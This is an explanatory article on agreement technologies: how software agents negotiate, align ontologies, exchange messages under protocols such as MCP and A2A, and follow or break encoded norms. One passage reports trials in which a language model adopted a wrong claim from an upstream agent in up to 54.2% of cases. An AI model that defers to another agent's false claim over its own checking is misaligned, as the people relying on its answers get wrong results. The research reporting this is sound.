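# Agreement technologies: how software agents form, govern and keep agreements in open systems

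## Open systems and the idea of computing by agreement

Agreement technologies are computer systems in which programs acting for different people or organisations bargain and agree on how they will interact. The term also refers to a research programme that took shape in Europe in the mid-2000s. In the foreword to Ossowski's handbook *Agreement Technologies* (2013), the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge described the field as dealing with situations where the parties' preferences and beliefs differ. The research concerns programs that cannot simply follow a common plan, as programs with the same owner and aim could.

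Suppose two bakeries buy flour through software agents that meet for the first time on an online marketplace. Flour costs 10 euros a sack, but the mill charges 8 euros on orders of 1,000 sacks or more, and each bakery needs 500. If they pool their orders, each saves 1,000 euros. Neither agent can look inside the other, because different companies wrote them, each runs on its own firm's computers, and each holds figures its owner has reason to keep secret, such as the highest price the owner would pay. Neither can tell the other what to do, because the bakeries have no common manager. Each agent can send messages, read the replies, and find out later whether the other bakery placed its order.

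In this field, an agent is a program that acts on its own towards goals, usually on behalf of a person or organisation. The handbook's opening chapter, *Agreement Technologies: A Computing Perspective* (Ossowski, Sierra and Botti, 2013), uses a description from 1995, in which an agent does most of its work without direct intervention, interacts with other agents and with people, responds in time to changes around it, and takes the initiative when an opportunity arises. A language-model agent is one whose decisions come from a large language model, a system that has learned from huge quantities of text to produce more text. An open system, such as the marketplace, is one that agents from different designers may join or leave, and that has no information about its members' internal workings.

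Billhardt, Fernández and colleagues (2018) explain in *Agreement Technologies for Coordination in Smart Cities* that in early research on multi-agent systems, a single designer controlled every agent and could make them all benevolent. The whole system then had one utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is. In an open system, the designer can't assume benevolence, and each agent has its own utility function. A self-interested agent chooses whatever scores highest on its own function, regardless of the effect on others. When several such agents meet, the usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone.

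A Nash equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. Suppose a rival mill offers a single lot of 500 sacks at 7 euros each after the bakeries' agents have agreed to pool their orders. An agent that drops the pooled order and takes the whole lot saves its bakery 1,500 euros and leaves the other bakery paying the full price. If both agents drop out, they split the lot and buy the rest at 10 euros a sack.

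| Savings in euros | Bakery B keeps to the deal | Bakery B defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery A keeps to the deal | A 1,000, B 1,000 | A 0, B 1,500 |
| Bakery A defaults | A 1,500, B 0 | A 750, B 750 |

Whatever B does, A saves more by defaulting, and the same holds for B. In the only equilibrium, both default and save 750 euros each, when they could have saved 1,000.

Billhardt and colleagues distinguish two approaches to such a problem. The designer of a single agent looks for its best response to the others, while the designer of the marketplace can change the rules. Suppose the marketplace charges 800 euros for breaking a pooled order. An agent that defaults on a partner that keeps to the deal now ends up with 700 euros, less than the 1,000 it would get by keeping to it. If both default, each loses 50 euros, whereas an agent that keeps to the deal when its partner defaults ends up with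 zero. Keeping to the deal is now the better choice whatever the partner does, provided that the marketplace detects defaults and can collect the charge.

### Two phases and a run-time check

*Agreement Computing*, a short paper by Sierra, Botti and Ossowski (2011), gives the clearest statement of the programme's central proposal. It begins with the agreements that ordinary programming already relies on. Programmers and the designers of a programming language share an understanding of what a variable or a loop is, though the two groups never discuss it. On larger projects, managers and programmers also write down how the components of a system will fit together, and testers later check the product against those documents. In both cases people make all the agreements before the program runs. The bakeries' agents have no such agreements to rely on, because their programmers did not know of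 each other.

Sierra and colleagues therefore want the programs to produce the agreement themselves, while running. An agreement in their sense is an explicit description of how two independent pieces of code will work together. In every interaction, the agents first generate an agreement or select one from a stock, then carry it out. In a long relationship they can also revise it. The researchers apply this scheme to agents, web services, the nodes of file-sharing networks and shared computing grids, though in some of these the agreement stays implicit.

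An agreement can cover several different things, and most real ones would cover all of them at once:

- the meaning of what the agents exchange, such as whether a "sack" holds 25 or 50 kilograms;
- constraints on the work each side does, such as how quickly it must answer or how accurate a figure must be;
- properties of the values exchanged, for example that quantities come in multiples of 50;
- the protocol, meaning who may send which message when, and what happens if something goes wrong.

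The proposal introduces an operation called agreement-checking, modelled on type-checking. If a procedure that multiplies a price by a quantity declares that it needs two numbers, a type-checker rejects any call that supplies a word in place of either number. Agreement-checking would likewise compare an interaction with the agreement that governs it. If bakery B's agent sends a quantity in kilograms when the agreement specifies sacks, the check fails.

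The comparison is limited because many languages complete their type-checking before the program starts, so the faulty call never happens. An agreement-checker works on conduct as it occurs, and it cannot establish that B has failed to place its order until the deadline has passed. It therefore detects the most expensive kind of failure but does not prevent it. Sierra and colleagues accept this, writing that signing an agreement gives no complete guarantee because a self-interested agent may break its word when it stands to gain. COST, the European body that later funded the programme's network, likewise says in its official description that an agent may choose whether to fulfil an agreement, although it should do so when the agreement obliges it to.

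Stronger assurance is available when code travels to another machine. The code can carry a formal proof that it has some property, and the receiving machine can verify the proof before running the code. This does not help the bakeries, whose agents stay on their own servers, as most web services do. Cryptography can establish which agent signed the flour deal, but not whether that agent's bakery will send the order, and Sierra and colleagues knew of no definitive solution for code running remotely.

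Engineers normally work out how a system will behave from the behaviour of its parts. They can't do this when the parts are black boxes, so the paper argues that negotiation is the only way for agents to reach agreements. That seems too strong, because an agent can accept a standard contract written by a third party, and the paper allows for selecting an agreement as well as generating one. The argument does support the weaker claim that no one can impose the terms on the agents from inside their code.

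*Agreement Computing* is more a list of research problems than a design. It contains no language for writing agreements, no working checker and no experiment. The closest thing to a ready-made notation it could cite for the order of activities in an agreement came from electronic institutions, which are software that defines and runs the rules under which agents meet.

### The five layers

The research problems fall into five areas: semantics, norms, organisations, argumentation and negotiation, and trust. Ossowski and colleagues arrange them as a tower in which each level supplies something to the levels above. In their account, the lower levels define and narrow the set of possible agreements, and the agents then choose one. Some made-up numbers for the flour order illustrate this narrowing.

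Semantics comes first because agents that attach different meanings to the same words can both accept a deal without agreeing on its terms. Once the two agents share a vocabulary, they can describe a set of possible deals. For example, either bakery may act as lead buyer, delivery may fall on any of five weekdays, payment may be due on delivery or after 30 or 60 days, and bakery A may pay from 0% to 100% of the delivery charge in steps of 10%. That makes 2 × 5 × 3 × 11 = 330 possible agreements.

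Norms, the rules about what agents must, may or must not do, remove some of them. If the marketplace forbids payment terms longer than 30 days, 220 remain. Organisations narrow the space further by defining roles, each role's powers and the relations between roles. If only a firm with a registered warehouse may take the role of lead buyer, and only bakery A has one, the number falls to 110.

In the next layer up, the agents negotiate by exchanging offers to settle on one of the 110. Argumentation adds reasons to the offers. If an agent explains that its bakery is closed on Mondays, the other side has grounds to stop proposing Mondays, which a bare refusal would not provide.

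Trust is at the top. It summarises how earlier agreements turned out, so that an agent can decide whether to sign with the same partner again and on what terms. Two agents that have never met have no such history, so Sierra and colleagues want to use reputation measures, based on others' reports, to start the first agreements.

Information mostly flows up the tower, but some of it should flow back down. Ossowski and colleagues treat norms and trust as two approaches to security, with norms working before the event and trust after it, and they expect the results of trust models to influence how norms change. If the marketplace's records showed that most defaults came from firms in their first month, its operator could require a deposit from newcomers. The two approaches also substitute for each other. In *Agreement Technologies: Insights from COST Action IC0801*, the slides for a talk at Oxford,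 Ossowski (2013) says that the more norms a system can enforce, the less its members need to rely on trust, but that enforcement has a cost. The 800-euro fine protects a bakery from a partner it knows nothing about, but somebody has to pay for monitoring the orders.

The tower oversimplifies how its layers depend on each other. Sierra and colleagues point out that agents may have to agree on which norms to apply, in which case the second layer needs the fourth. Ossowski and colleagues acknowledge that some techniques, including coordination mechanisms and the infrastructure that agents run on, span all five layers. The tower is more useful as a list of ways an agreement between strangers can fail. The agents may misunderstand each other, agree to something forbidden, lack the authority to sign, find no terms that suit both, or break their word.

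### Origins, 2004 to 2013

According to Ossowski's preface to the handbook, Wooldridge introduced the term "agreement technologies" in conversations at a 2004 conference on autonomous agents. The computer scientist Nicholas Jennings, then at Southampton, used it as the title of a keynote lecture in September 2005. Its abstract, Jennings (2005), *Agreement technologies*, concerns agents that negotiate, and describes systems of such agents as fast becoming commonplace in networked computing. In 2007 Carles Sierra, of the Spanish research council's artificial intelligence institute near Barcelona, widened the scope by defining the five areas for a large national project under Spain's Consolider scheme.

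A European network, COST Action IC0801, followed from October 2008 to October 2012, with one working group for each of the five areas. Ossowski, who chaired it, counted 25 participating countries, 193 working-group members and a total budget of 433,281 euros, or roughly 2,200 euros per member over the four years. COST funds cooperation between researchers whose projects are nationally funded, so the budget was not meant to pay for the research itself. Half of it went on meetings and 28 per cent on short research visits. The network arranged 94 of these visits, which lasted 30 days on average.

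The network held the first International Conference on Agreement Technologies in Dubrovnik in October 2012, with 71 submissions and 80 attendees. More than 90 members contributed to the handbook, which came out in January 2013 and has 37 chapters, eight of them on applications. Most of the areas it covers were already separate research fields before anyone spoke of agreement technologies. The programme added the claim that they belonged together, connected by the idea of agreement.

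### Two meanings of "agreement"

The cognitive scientist Fabio Paglieri, a contributor to the handbook, thought this connecting idea needed more care. In *Agreements as the grease (not the glue) of society* (2013), he grants that agreements keep people together, as the common metaphor of glue suggests, but regards this as a means. People cooperate to do things none of them could do alone, and agreements help their separate efforts mesh, as grease helps the parts of a machine.

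Paglieri then distinguishes two senses of "agreement". If Adam and Eve each independently believe that Paris is the capital of France, they are *in agreement*. If they agree to visit Paris on their honeymoon, they *have an agreement*, and each is committed to the trip. Either can exist without the other. Adam and Eve may have settled on Paris as a compromise although neither thinks it the best destination, and they may both intend to run the same marathon without having agreed to do so.

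Having an agreement also requires that the parties could have refused. Paglieri tests this with the example of a man who hands over 10,000 dollars. If the man is hypnotized, he has no agreement with the hypnotist, and if he is held at gunpoint, one could call it an agreement only ironically. If kidnappers are holding his son, he does have an agreement with them, because he could have refused, though with terrible consequences. These are intuitions about English usage, and the line between the gunman and the kidnappers is hard to defend, since the man at gunpoint could also have refused. The main distinction, between sharing a belief and having an agreement, does not depend on that line. Someone who stops believing that Paris is the capital of France breaks no promise, but someone who cancels an agreed honeymoon does.

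"Agreement" in the programme's definition must therefore mean having an agreement. An agreement can be checked only if a party can violate it, and in an open system the checker can observe what agents do but not what they believe. This applies even to agreements about meaning. According to Paglieri, people cannot come to believe something by stipulating it, but they can commit to acting in a certain way, and he explains conventions as agreements of this kind. Two agents that agree that a sack means 25 kilograms have committed to using the word that way in their messages, whatever their internal databases contain. The parties also don't need a common goal or fair terms. A flour deal that makes bakery A pay nine tenths of the delivery charge can pass the check just as an even split can.

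A second point of Paglieri's complicates the requirement that the agents produce the agreement themselves. Norms help agents reach agreements, but they have force only among parties that already agree on what the norms are and accept being subject to them. Human societies often develop this initial agreement spontaneously, whereas Paglieri's impression was that designers of agreement technologies mostly wrote it into the system. The flour example fits that impression, since the agents generate the deal, but people wrote the marketplace's rules and each bakery accepted them when it registered.

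The distinction also affects how much agreement a designer should want. When parties fail to agree on an action, they lose the gains from cooperation. Differences of belief can be useful, though, and Paglieri cites research on the "wisdom of crowds", which links a group's accuracy to the variety and independence of its members' opinions. Buyers and sellers already have conflicting aims, so a marketplace can concentrate on helping them agree. Paglieri thinks designers of more autonomous agents will also have to build in sources of disagreement. If every bakery's agent took its forecast of flour prices from the agents it pools with, pooling would go smoothly, but one bad forecast would make them all buy at the wrong time.

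## Agreeing on what messages mean

An agreement-checker can reject a message that has a word where a number belongs, but it misses many misunderstandings. Suppose a buyer and a seller of apples each have a software agent. The buyer's agent asks the price of 50 boxes of 10 kilos each, and the seller's agent answers "price: 2". The seller's system lists prices in euros per kilo, but the buyer's uses euros per box. The buyer's agent accepts and expects a bill for 100 euros, but the seller sends one for 1,000. Both agents followed the protocol, and every message had the correct format. Comparing the bill with the agreement doesn't show which amount is right, because the agreement contains the same ambiguous word.

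### From two vocabularies to an alignment

An ontology is a formal vocabulary of the concepts in a domain and the relations between them. The seller's ontology has the terms "price" (euros per kilo) and "carton price" (euros per box). The buyer's ontology has "price" (euros per box) and "kilo rate" (euros per kilo). The problem would disappear if everyone used one standard ontology, but each firm would have to reorganise its records around terms that suit another business, and nobody can force it to do that in an open system.

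The alternative is an ontology alignment, a set of correspondences between the terms of two ontologies. Vouros (2012), in *Decentralized Semantic Coordination Through Belief Propagation*, writes a correspondence as (E₁, E₂, r, γ), where E₁ and E₂ are terms from the two ontologies, r is the relation between them, such as equivalence, and γ is the confidence that the relation holds. The correct alignment here pairs the seller's "price" with the buyer's "kilo rate", and the seller's "carton price" with the buyer's "price".

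Matching software lists candidate pairs of terms and scores each pair on several kinds of evidence. A name matcher might count how many letters must change to turn one label into the other. A structural matcher compares each term's neighbours. The seller's "price" and the buyer's "kilo rate" both connect to a weight, whereas the buyer's "price" connects to a box. An instance matcher compares data. If both firms kept records of last month's deliveries, a delivery listed as 2 under the seller's "price" would be listed as 20 under the buyer's "price" and 2 under "kilo rate". These kinds of evidence can conflict. Here, the two "price" terms match by name, but the seller's "price" matches "kilo rate" by structure and data.

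| Seller's "price" paired with | Names | Structure | Instances | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's "price" | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| Buyer's "kilo rate" | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.60 |

The last step is to select matches, for example by keeping the best-scoring partner for each term. Here the average gives the right answer, while a program that looked only at names would choose the wrong one with full confidence. One weakness of averaging is that no theory governs how matchers set these numbers, so 0.8 from one tool may not mean the same as 0.8 from another (Isaac, Trojahn and colleagues, 2008, *Using quantitative aspects of alignment generation for argumentation on mappings*).

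Sometimes a term has no single equivalent. If the buyer had no "kilo rate", the agents would need the formula "price per box equals price per kilo times kilos per box". The textbook *Ontology Matching* allows correspondences between formulas as well as simple terms. Much of the research on agents that settle their own alignments is narrower. Vouros, for instance, deals only with equivalences between classes, which can't express unit conversions.

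### Arguing over a correspondence

Two agents with different matchers and different records will often arrive at different alignments. Burato, Cristani and Viganò (2011), in *Meaning Negotiation as Inference*, list four ways to resolve the difference. An outside agent can decide for everyone, an outside agent can choose among the parties' proposals, the parties can merge their definitions, or they can negotiate. In their negotiation model, each agent's definition has a "stubborn" part, which it will not give up, and a "flexible" part, which it may give up. Two agents take turns proposing definitions and making concessions until they propose the same one or run out of proposals. With more than two agents, the model adds a referee and works like an auction, because n agents without a referee could need up to n(n − 1)/2 separate negotiations.

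This suits a word like "vehicle", the paper's own example, where one party's definition mentions a tow bar and the other's does not. It suits the apples example less well, because if both firms treat the unit as a non-negotiable part of their definitions, the negotiation fails, even though converting between units would let both keep their own usage.

In argumentation, agents keep their definitions unchanged and argue about the correspondences between terms. Much of a chapter by Cássia Trojahn and George Vouros in Ossowski's handbook covers this approach, including one version that relies on the strength of arguments and another that relies on votes. Isaac, Trojahn and colleagues had earlier defined and tested both. In their scheme, an argument specifies two terms, a relation between them, a strength from 0 to 1, a source, and a plus or minus sign for or against the correspondence. Arguments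 about the same pair with opposite signs attack each other. As in Phan Minh Dung's 1995 general theory of argumentation, an argument stands if accepted arguments defeat every argument that defeats it.

The two versions differ over which attacks succeed:

- By strength, argument *a* defeats argument *b* if str(*a*) > str(*b*).
- By plurality vote, *a* defeats *b* if more arguments support *a* than support *b*.

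Each agent ranks the sources and uses its ranking to break ties. A correspondence is "objectively acceptable" if it survives under every agent's ranking, and "subjectively acceptable" if it survives under at least one.

In the apple example, any score below 0.5 in the earlier table counts as an argument against the pair, and the argument's strength is 1 minus the score.

| Seller's "price" equals | Names | Structure | Instances | Result by strength | Result by votes |
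|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's "price" | for, 1.0 | against, 0.7 | against, 0.9 | accept | reject |
| Buyer's "kilo rate" | against, 0.8 | for, 0.7 | for, 0.9 | accept | accept |

In the first row, the name matcher's argument is stronger than either objection, so the wrong correspondence survives when arguments are compared by strength. In the second row, the name matcher's objection defeats the structural argument, but the instance argument defeats that objection, so the correct correspondence also survives. Comparing strength therefore leaves the agents with two incompatible answers, while voting gives them only the right one. But voting would also fail if two more matchers that compare names were added, because they would repeat the first one's mistake and the wrong correspondence would win by three votes to two.

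Isaac and colleagues tried the methods on two collections at the National Library of the Netherlands. Librarians had indexed one collection with a thesaurus of about 35,000 concepts and the other with a thesaurus of about 5,000. Some 250,000 books had entries from both, so the researchers translated each book's entries from the larger thesaurus to the smaller and compared the result with what the librarians had chosen. Three of the six matchers came from an international matching competition, and the team had built the other three.

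Most matchers report only the pairs they accept, so the researchers had to create the arguments against pairs themselves. In the main settings, if a matcher did not report a pair, they counted that as an argument against the pair, with strength 1. They also tried a third method, the Borda count, which replaces an argument's raw confidence with its rank among all arguments from the same matcher. This avoids comparing numbers on different scales. The table gives the average overlap between translated and original entries, where 100% is a perfect match.

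| Method | Competition matchers | Team's own matchers | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single matcher | 31.4% | 29.9% | 31.4% |
| Keep every correspondence | 26.0% | 12.3% | 11.4% |
| Strength | 7.2% | 31.3% | 6.8% |
| Plurality vote | 27.4% | 29.2% | 7.3% |
| Borda count | 25.9% | 12.2% | 6.9% |

Voting beat the simple union in both groups of three matchers but not with all six, probably because the laxer matchers supplied enough votes to protect bad correspondences. The strength method did badly wherever one matcher missed many good pairs, because a pair it missed could be rejected even when all the others supported it. The researchers called their results inconclusive, but saw some value in doing as well as the best single tool when nobody knows in advance which tool that is. However, the user would then have to know which argumentation method to choose, and the results for strength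 alone ranged from 7% to 31% depending on the group.

### Alignment as joint optimisation

The handbook's other approach is distributed constraint optimisation, in which each agent controls one choice, constraints link the choices, and the agents look for the combination with the highest total payoff. Spiliopoulos and Vouros (2012), in *Synthesizing Ontology Alignment Methods Using the Max-Sum Algorithm*, assign a small agent to each pairing of a term with a matching method. In Vouros's version for networks of separate systems, the payoff is the confidence in each chosen correspondence plus 1 for every constraint the choices satisfy. The main constraint is that if one term is a kind of another, the terms they are matched with must be related in the same way.

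Suppose the seller also has a "sale price", which is a kind of "price", and the buyer has a "discounted rate", which is a kind of "kilo rate". A matcher pairs "sale price" with "discounted rate" at 0.8. It pairs the seller's "price" with the buyer's "price" at 0.7 and with "kilo rate" at 0.5. Taken alone, "price" would go to "price". The agent for "sale price" now sends the agent for "price" a message with the best payoff it can offer for each choice:

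- If "price" goes to "price", the constraint fails and the message value is 0.8. The total is 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5.
- If "price" goes to "kilo rate", the constraint holds and the value is 0.8 + 1 = 1.8. The total is 0.5 + 1.8 = 2.3.

So the agent for "price" switches to "kilo rate". In larger networks, each agent adds up the messages from its neighbours and sends out revised ones, a procedure called max-plus. Vouros notes that max-plus is not guaranteed to find the best combination when the links between agents form loops.

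Loops between whole systems are useful, however, because they let a system test its alignment. The seller's system sends a term to the buyer's, which translates it back, perhaps through several other systems. If "price" comes back as "carton price", at least one correspondence on the route is wrong or disputed. If it comes back as "price", the seller's system treats this as positive feedback. Two systems that both match terms by name would pass this test and still misprice the apples. Vouros does not guarantee that an agreed correspondence is correct.

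The method also assumes that every agent wants the highest total. This is reasonable for the small agents within one firm's system, but much less so for a buyer and a seller. The seller in the example gains 900 euros from the misunderstanding if it can collect the bill. Under argumentation by strength, an agent could get its preferred reading accepted by reporting a confidence of 1.

### What the sender is doing

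An alignment covers what the words in a message mean, but the buyer's agent also has to know what the seller's agent is doing when it sends "price: 2". It might be making an offer, reporting yesterday's price or proposing a figure for discussion. Agent communication languages label each message with the act it performs. This approach draws on speech-act theory, the philosophical account of how people act by speaking. Liu (2026), in *The Civilization Framework*, credits KQML (the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) with first building the theory into messages between agents.

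FIPA-ACL, from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, standardised 22 acts and gave each a formal precondition and an intended effect. To "inform" another agent of something, the sender must believe it and must not think that the receiver already has a view on it. The intended effect is that the receiver comes to believe it too. A message can also name the ontology that its content uses. If the message had named its ontology, the buyer's agent could at least have detected that it needed an alignment.

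The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that nobody outside an agent can check what it believes or intends. If the seller's agent "informs" the buyer's that apples cost 2 euros while its own records show 3, it violates the standard, but neither the buyer nor the marketplace can tell this from the messages. A designer who controls every agent could inspect their code, so the objection applies mainly to open systems, which most need a standard. Singh proposed defining a message by the public commitment it creates instead. According to Liu, the first generation of agent languages died out partly because of Singh's objection, and also because they relied on heavy ontology machinery and fit poorly with the web.

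### Protocols for language-model agents

Two newer protocols serve agents built on language models. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, standardises how an agent connects to tools, such as a database or a price list. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in 2025, standardises how one agent delegates a task to another. An MCP tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for its inputs. An A2A agent publishes a "card" that describes its skills. Both protocols specify the form of an exchange, but most of its meaning depends on the text inside. For example, a schema can require "price" to be a number, but the unit appears only if a developer put it in a field name or a description.

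This works better than it would have for older agents. A language model that reads "2 euros per kilo" can convert the figure to a price per box without an alignment, which simple equivalences could not do. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, describe natural language as very flexible but warn that it is prone to ambiguity, and ask how such agents will avoid the misreadings that formal languages were meant to prevent. Messages can also omit necessary details. In Liu's example, an engineer's assistant writes an installation guide for a colleague's assistant but leaves out the settings and software versions, and the two people have to go back and forth three times to find what is missing.

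The agents must also keep track of what they have agreed. According to Liu, MCP's 2026 revision removes connection state so that any copy of a server can answer any request, while A2A keeps the state of a task on the server. If two agents agree on Monday that prices are per kilo, MCP will not carry that over to Tuesday's connection, so the agent has to repeat it or record it elsewhere. Liu proposes that both parties store their commitments in lasting ledgers that any of their agents can read.

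A language model can also judge a correspondence that another agent proposes, but it may give too much weight to the proposal. Liu ran 1,908 trials in which one leading model answered questions after receiving a wrong claim from an upstream source. When the model had full means of checking the claim, it adopted it in 4.2% of cases. When those means were restricted, it adopted the claim in 54.2% of cases if it saw the claim first, and in 31.6% if it had already committed to its own answer. The prompts differed in length, which may explain part of the gap between the last two figures, and Liu treats the results as exploratory because the trials failed a planned check on the model's use of tools. Liu measured wrong answers rather than wrong correspondences, but if the effect carries over, the buyer's agent in the apple trade could take the simple precaution of working out its own reading of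 "price" from old invoices before it sees the seller's.

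## How norms are represented, followed and broken

Two agents that share a vocabulary can still disagree about what follows from a message. Suppose growers sell tulips through an online auction, and a florist's agent sends "bid 300" for a lot. Everyone may read this as 300 euros for the whole lot, but the auction still needs norms to settle whether the florist has to buy and what happens if the florist doesn't pay.

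Regulative norms govern actions that agents could take even without the norms. They are obligations, permissions or prohibitions. In the auction, a winning bidder must pay within 48 hours, a bidder may inspect the tulips before the sale, and a grower must not bid on its own lot.

Constitutive norms create the acts and positions that other rules refer to. The philosopher John Searle gave them the form "X counts as Y in context C". Here, sending "bid 300" (X) counts as making a binding offer of 300 euros (Y) while the lot is open (C), and the highest offer when the clock reaches zero counts as a purchase. Agents cannot break a rule like this. A message that arrives a second late does not count as a bid, so sending it is not an offence. But constitutive norms determine who has the regulative duties. The florist must pay only because its message counted as the winning bid.

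### Writing a norm as code

A program needs more detail than "winners must pay". In AISB's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2005), Fabiola López y López, Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno proposed a general format in which a norm lists the agents it addresses, the agents that benefit, the circumstances in which it applies, any exceptions, the goals to achieve, and any rewards and punishments. Because the norm sets a goal instead of prescribing an action, the florist's agent can pay by card or bank transfer as long as the grower gets the money. The auction rule also needs a deadline and a repair, which is a step that limits the damage after a violation.

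| Part | In the tulip auction |
|---|---|
| Addressee | The winning bidder |
| Beneficiary | The grower |
| Condition | The bidder's offer was the highest when the lot closed |
| Content | The grower has received the price |
| Deadline | 48 hours after closing |
| Exception | No fine during a bank outage |
| Sanction | 100 euros from the bidder's deposit |
| Repair | The auctioneer offers the lot to the runner-up within 24 hours |

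Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, describe a language called NPL(s) for writing norms that a program can process. In that language, the auction rule could look like this:

```
norm pay: won(B,Lot,Price)
  -> obligation(B, not withdrawn(Lot), paid(B,Lot,Price), '48 hours')
  if unfulfilled: nonpayment(B,Lot) .

sanction-rule nonpayment(B,Lot): not bank_outage
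  -> sanction(B, fine(Lot,100)) .

norm collect: sanction(B, fine(Lot,X))
  -> obligation(auctioneer, true, deducted(B,X), '1 hour') .

norm resell: sanction(B, fine(Lot,X))
  -> obligation(auctioneer, true, offered_to_runner_up(Lot), '24 hours') .
```

Words that begin with a capital letter are variables, which the program replaces with a particular bidder, lot or amount. An obligation has four parts: the agent that owes it, a condition that must stay true for the obligation to continue, the goal, and the deadline. NPL(s) has no separate part for a repair, so the last norm expresses it as an obligation on the auctioneer.

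### From activation to sanction

Suppose the lot closes at nine on Monday morning and the florist has made the highest offer. The obligation to pay is now active, and it can end in three ways. If the grower withdraws the tulips, it becomes inactive. If the florist pays before nine on Wednesday, it is fulfilled. If the deadline passes before either happens, it is unfulfilled, and the program looks up the sanction rule. This obligation then expires, but the norm stays in force and will create a new one when the next lot closes.

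The program can detect a violation only from the facts it receives. If the auctioneer waits for growers to confirm each payment, a florist who paid on time can be recorded as a violator because the grower forgot to confirm. If the auctioneer assumes florists have paid until a grower complains, some who haven't will go undetected because the grower has already sold the tulips to someone else and doesn't bother to report them.

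Yan and colleagues point out that the program also can't collect the fine. It only computes that a sanction is due, and something else has to carry it out. In their example, an agent named Alice misses a three-second deadline, and a second norm gives an agent named Bob two seconds to fine her. If Bob fails, the program issues an order to remove him from the system. López y López and colleagues had noticed that such chains of enforcers could go on forever, and left the designer to decide where to stop. Yan and colleagues end theirs by assuming that the environment can remove Bob.

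A sanction can be a corrective action instead of a fine. Yan and colleagues also wrote norms for the control software of a laboratory yoghurt plant, where one agent estimates how fast liquid flows through a valve. If that agent's record falls below a threshold, the agent in charge of the filling station makes it adjust its estimate. After three violations in a row, it has to start a cleaning procedure, since residue may have clogged the valve. After five, the plant stops sending orders to the station and asks a person to repair it. The researchers left measuring any improvement in the physical plant to future work.

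### Deontic logic

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright founded deontic logic, the formal study of obligation and permission, in 1951. OA means "A is obligatory" and PA means "A is permitted", and the two are related in the same way as necessity and possibility. A is permitted when there is no obligation to avoid it, so PA is equivalent to ¬O¬A, where ¬ means "not". In the standard system, whatever is obligatory is also permitted.

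Deontic logic appeals to designers mainly because it separates what an agent should do from what it does. In their introduction to the 2005 proceedings, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen quote an older complaint that specifications of computer systems exclude illegal behaviour, which leaves no way to state what should happen if it occurs. The logician Alan Ross Anderson linked what an agent should do to what it does by defining A as obligatory when failing to do A necessarily leads to S, where S is a penalty or simply the fact that a violation has occurred.

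Some results of the standard system don't match how people understand ordinary rules. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) describe two well-known cases in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The system derives "you must post the letter or burn it" from "you must post the letter". It does not derive "you may eat an apple" from "you may eat an apple or a banana", although anyone given that permission would conclude that they may eat an apple.

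Duties that arise from a violation cause more serious trouble. Roderick Chisholm published the classic example in 1963, and the auction can supply one of the same form:

- The florist ought to pay: O(pay).
- It ought to be the case that if the florist pays, it collects the tulips: O(pay → collect).
- If the florist does not pay, it ought not to collect them: ¬pay → O(¬collect).
- The florist does not pay: ¬pay.

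The first two lines give O(collect), because in the standard system whatever follows from obligatory things is obligatory. The last two give O(¬collect). The system does not allow an act to be both obligatory and forbidden, so the four lines are inconsistent in it, even though they describe a sensible pair of rules and an ordinary default.

Norm-processing programs avoid the contradiction by creating duties only from events. In the code above, a duty to collect would appear once the florist had paid, and a ban on collecting once the deadline had passed without payment, so the two would never be active together. López y López and colleagues call such rules interlocking norms, in which the secondary norm applies when some agent has fulfilled or violated the primary one. The drawback is that such a program can't work out in advance everything an ideal buyer would have to do.

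Two norms can also conflict when nobody has broken either. Suppose the auction has long required its auctioneer to give growers the names of their buyers, and then adopts a general rule against passing on customers' names. Lawyers traditionally prefer the rule from the higher authority, the later rule, or the more specific one. A program can do the same if each norm carries its issuer, date and scope. Here both rules have the same issuer, but the ban is later and the older rule is more specific, so someone has to decide which test comes first. An agent that finds no such ranking can still choose the plan that violates the norms least. According to Yan and colleagues, the agent that Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2012) describe in *Nu-BDI* does this after marking each step of a plan with the norms that apply to it.

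### Regimentation and enforcement

Boella and colleagues use public transport to illustrate two ways of controlling conduct. At some metro stations nobody can get in without a ticket, a method researchers call regimentation. Under the other method, enforcement, a passenger can board a train without a ticket but may meet an inspector.

The auction can regiment acts that pass through its own software. It can refuse a bid below the minimum price, or any bid from the grower's account on the grower's own lot. It can't stop the grower from bidding through a friend or make the florist's bank transfer the money. It could demand the full 300 euros before accepting a bid, but that would tie up the florist's cash. Yan and colleagues add that regimentation limits agents' autonomy and that central control becomes impractical in large, distributed systems. Regimentation also stops people who have a good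 reason to break a rule.

Some designers have built the restriction into the agent instead. The NoA architecture, for example, filters out every action that would violate a norm the agent has adopted. This works for a firm that wants its own agent to follow norms, but other firms in the auction may not build in such a filter.

### When a self-interested agent complies

Under enforcement, a self-interested agent compares the gain from a violation with the risk of a sanction. Let g be the gain, s the sanction, p the probability that a violator receives the sanction, and q the probability that an agent that complied receives it by mistake. Relative to complying without a sanction, the expected results are:

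- for complying, −qs
- for violating, g − ps

Complying is better when −qs > g − ps, which rearranges to g < (p − q)s.

Suppose the florist wins the tulips for 300 euros and then finds the same flowers elsewhere for 270. Backing out would save it 30 euros. If the fine is 100 euros and one in ten paying florists is fined by mistake, the florist pays only if 30 < (p − 0.1) × 100, where p is the probability that the auction detects a florist that backs out. So p must be above 0.4, or above 0.3 if there are no mistakes. The table shows this threshold, q + g/s, where q is the probability of a mistaken fine, g is the gain from backing out and s is the fine.

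| Detection needed for g = 30 | q = 0 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 100 euros | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Fine of 200 euros | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The 800-euro charge in the flour market looked sufficient because the marketplace caught every default. A bakery that expects its partner to keep to the deal gains 500 euros by defaulting, so even without false accusations, the marketplace has to catch more than 62.5% of defaults to deter it. If the bakery expects its partner to default, it gains 750 euros by defaulting too, and the threshold rises to almost 94%.

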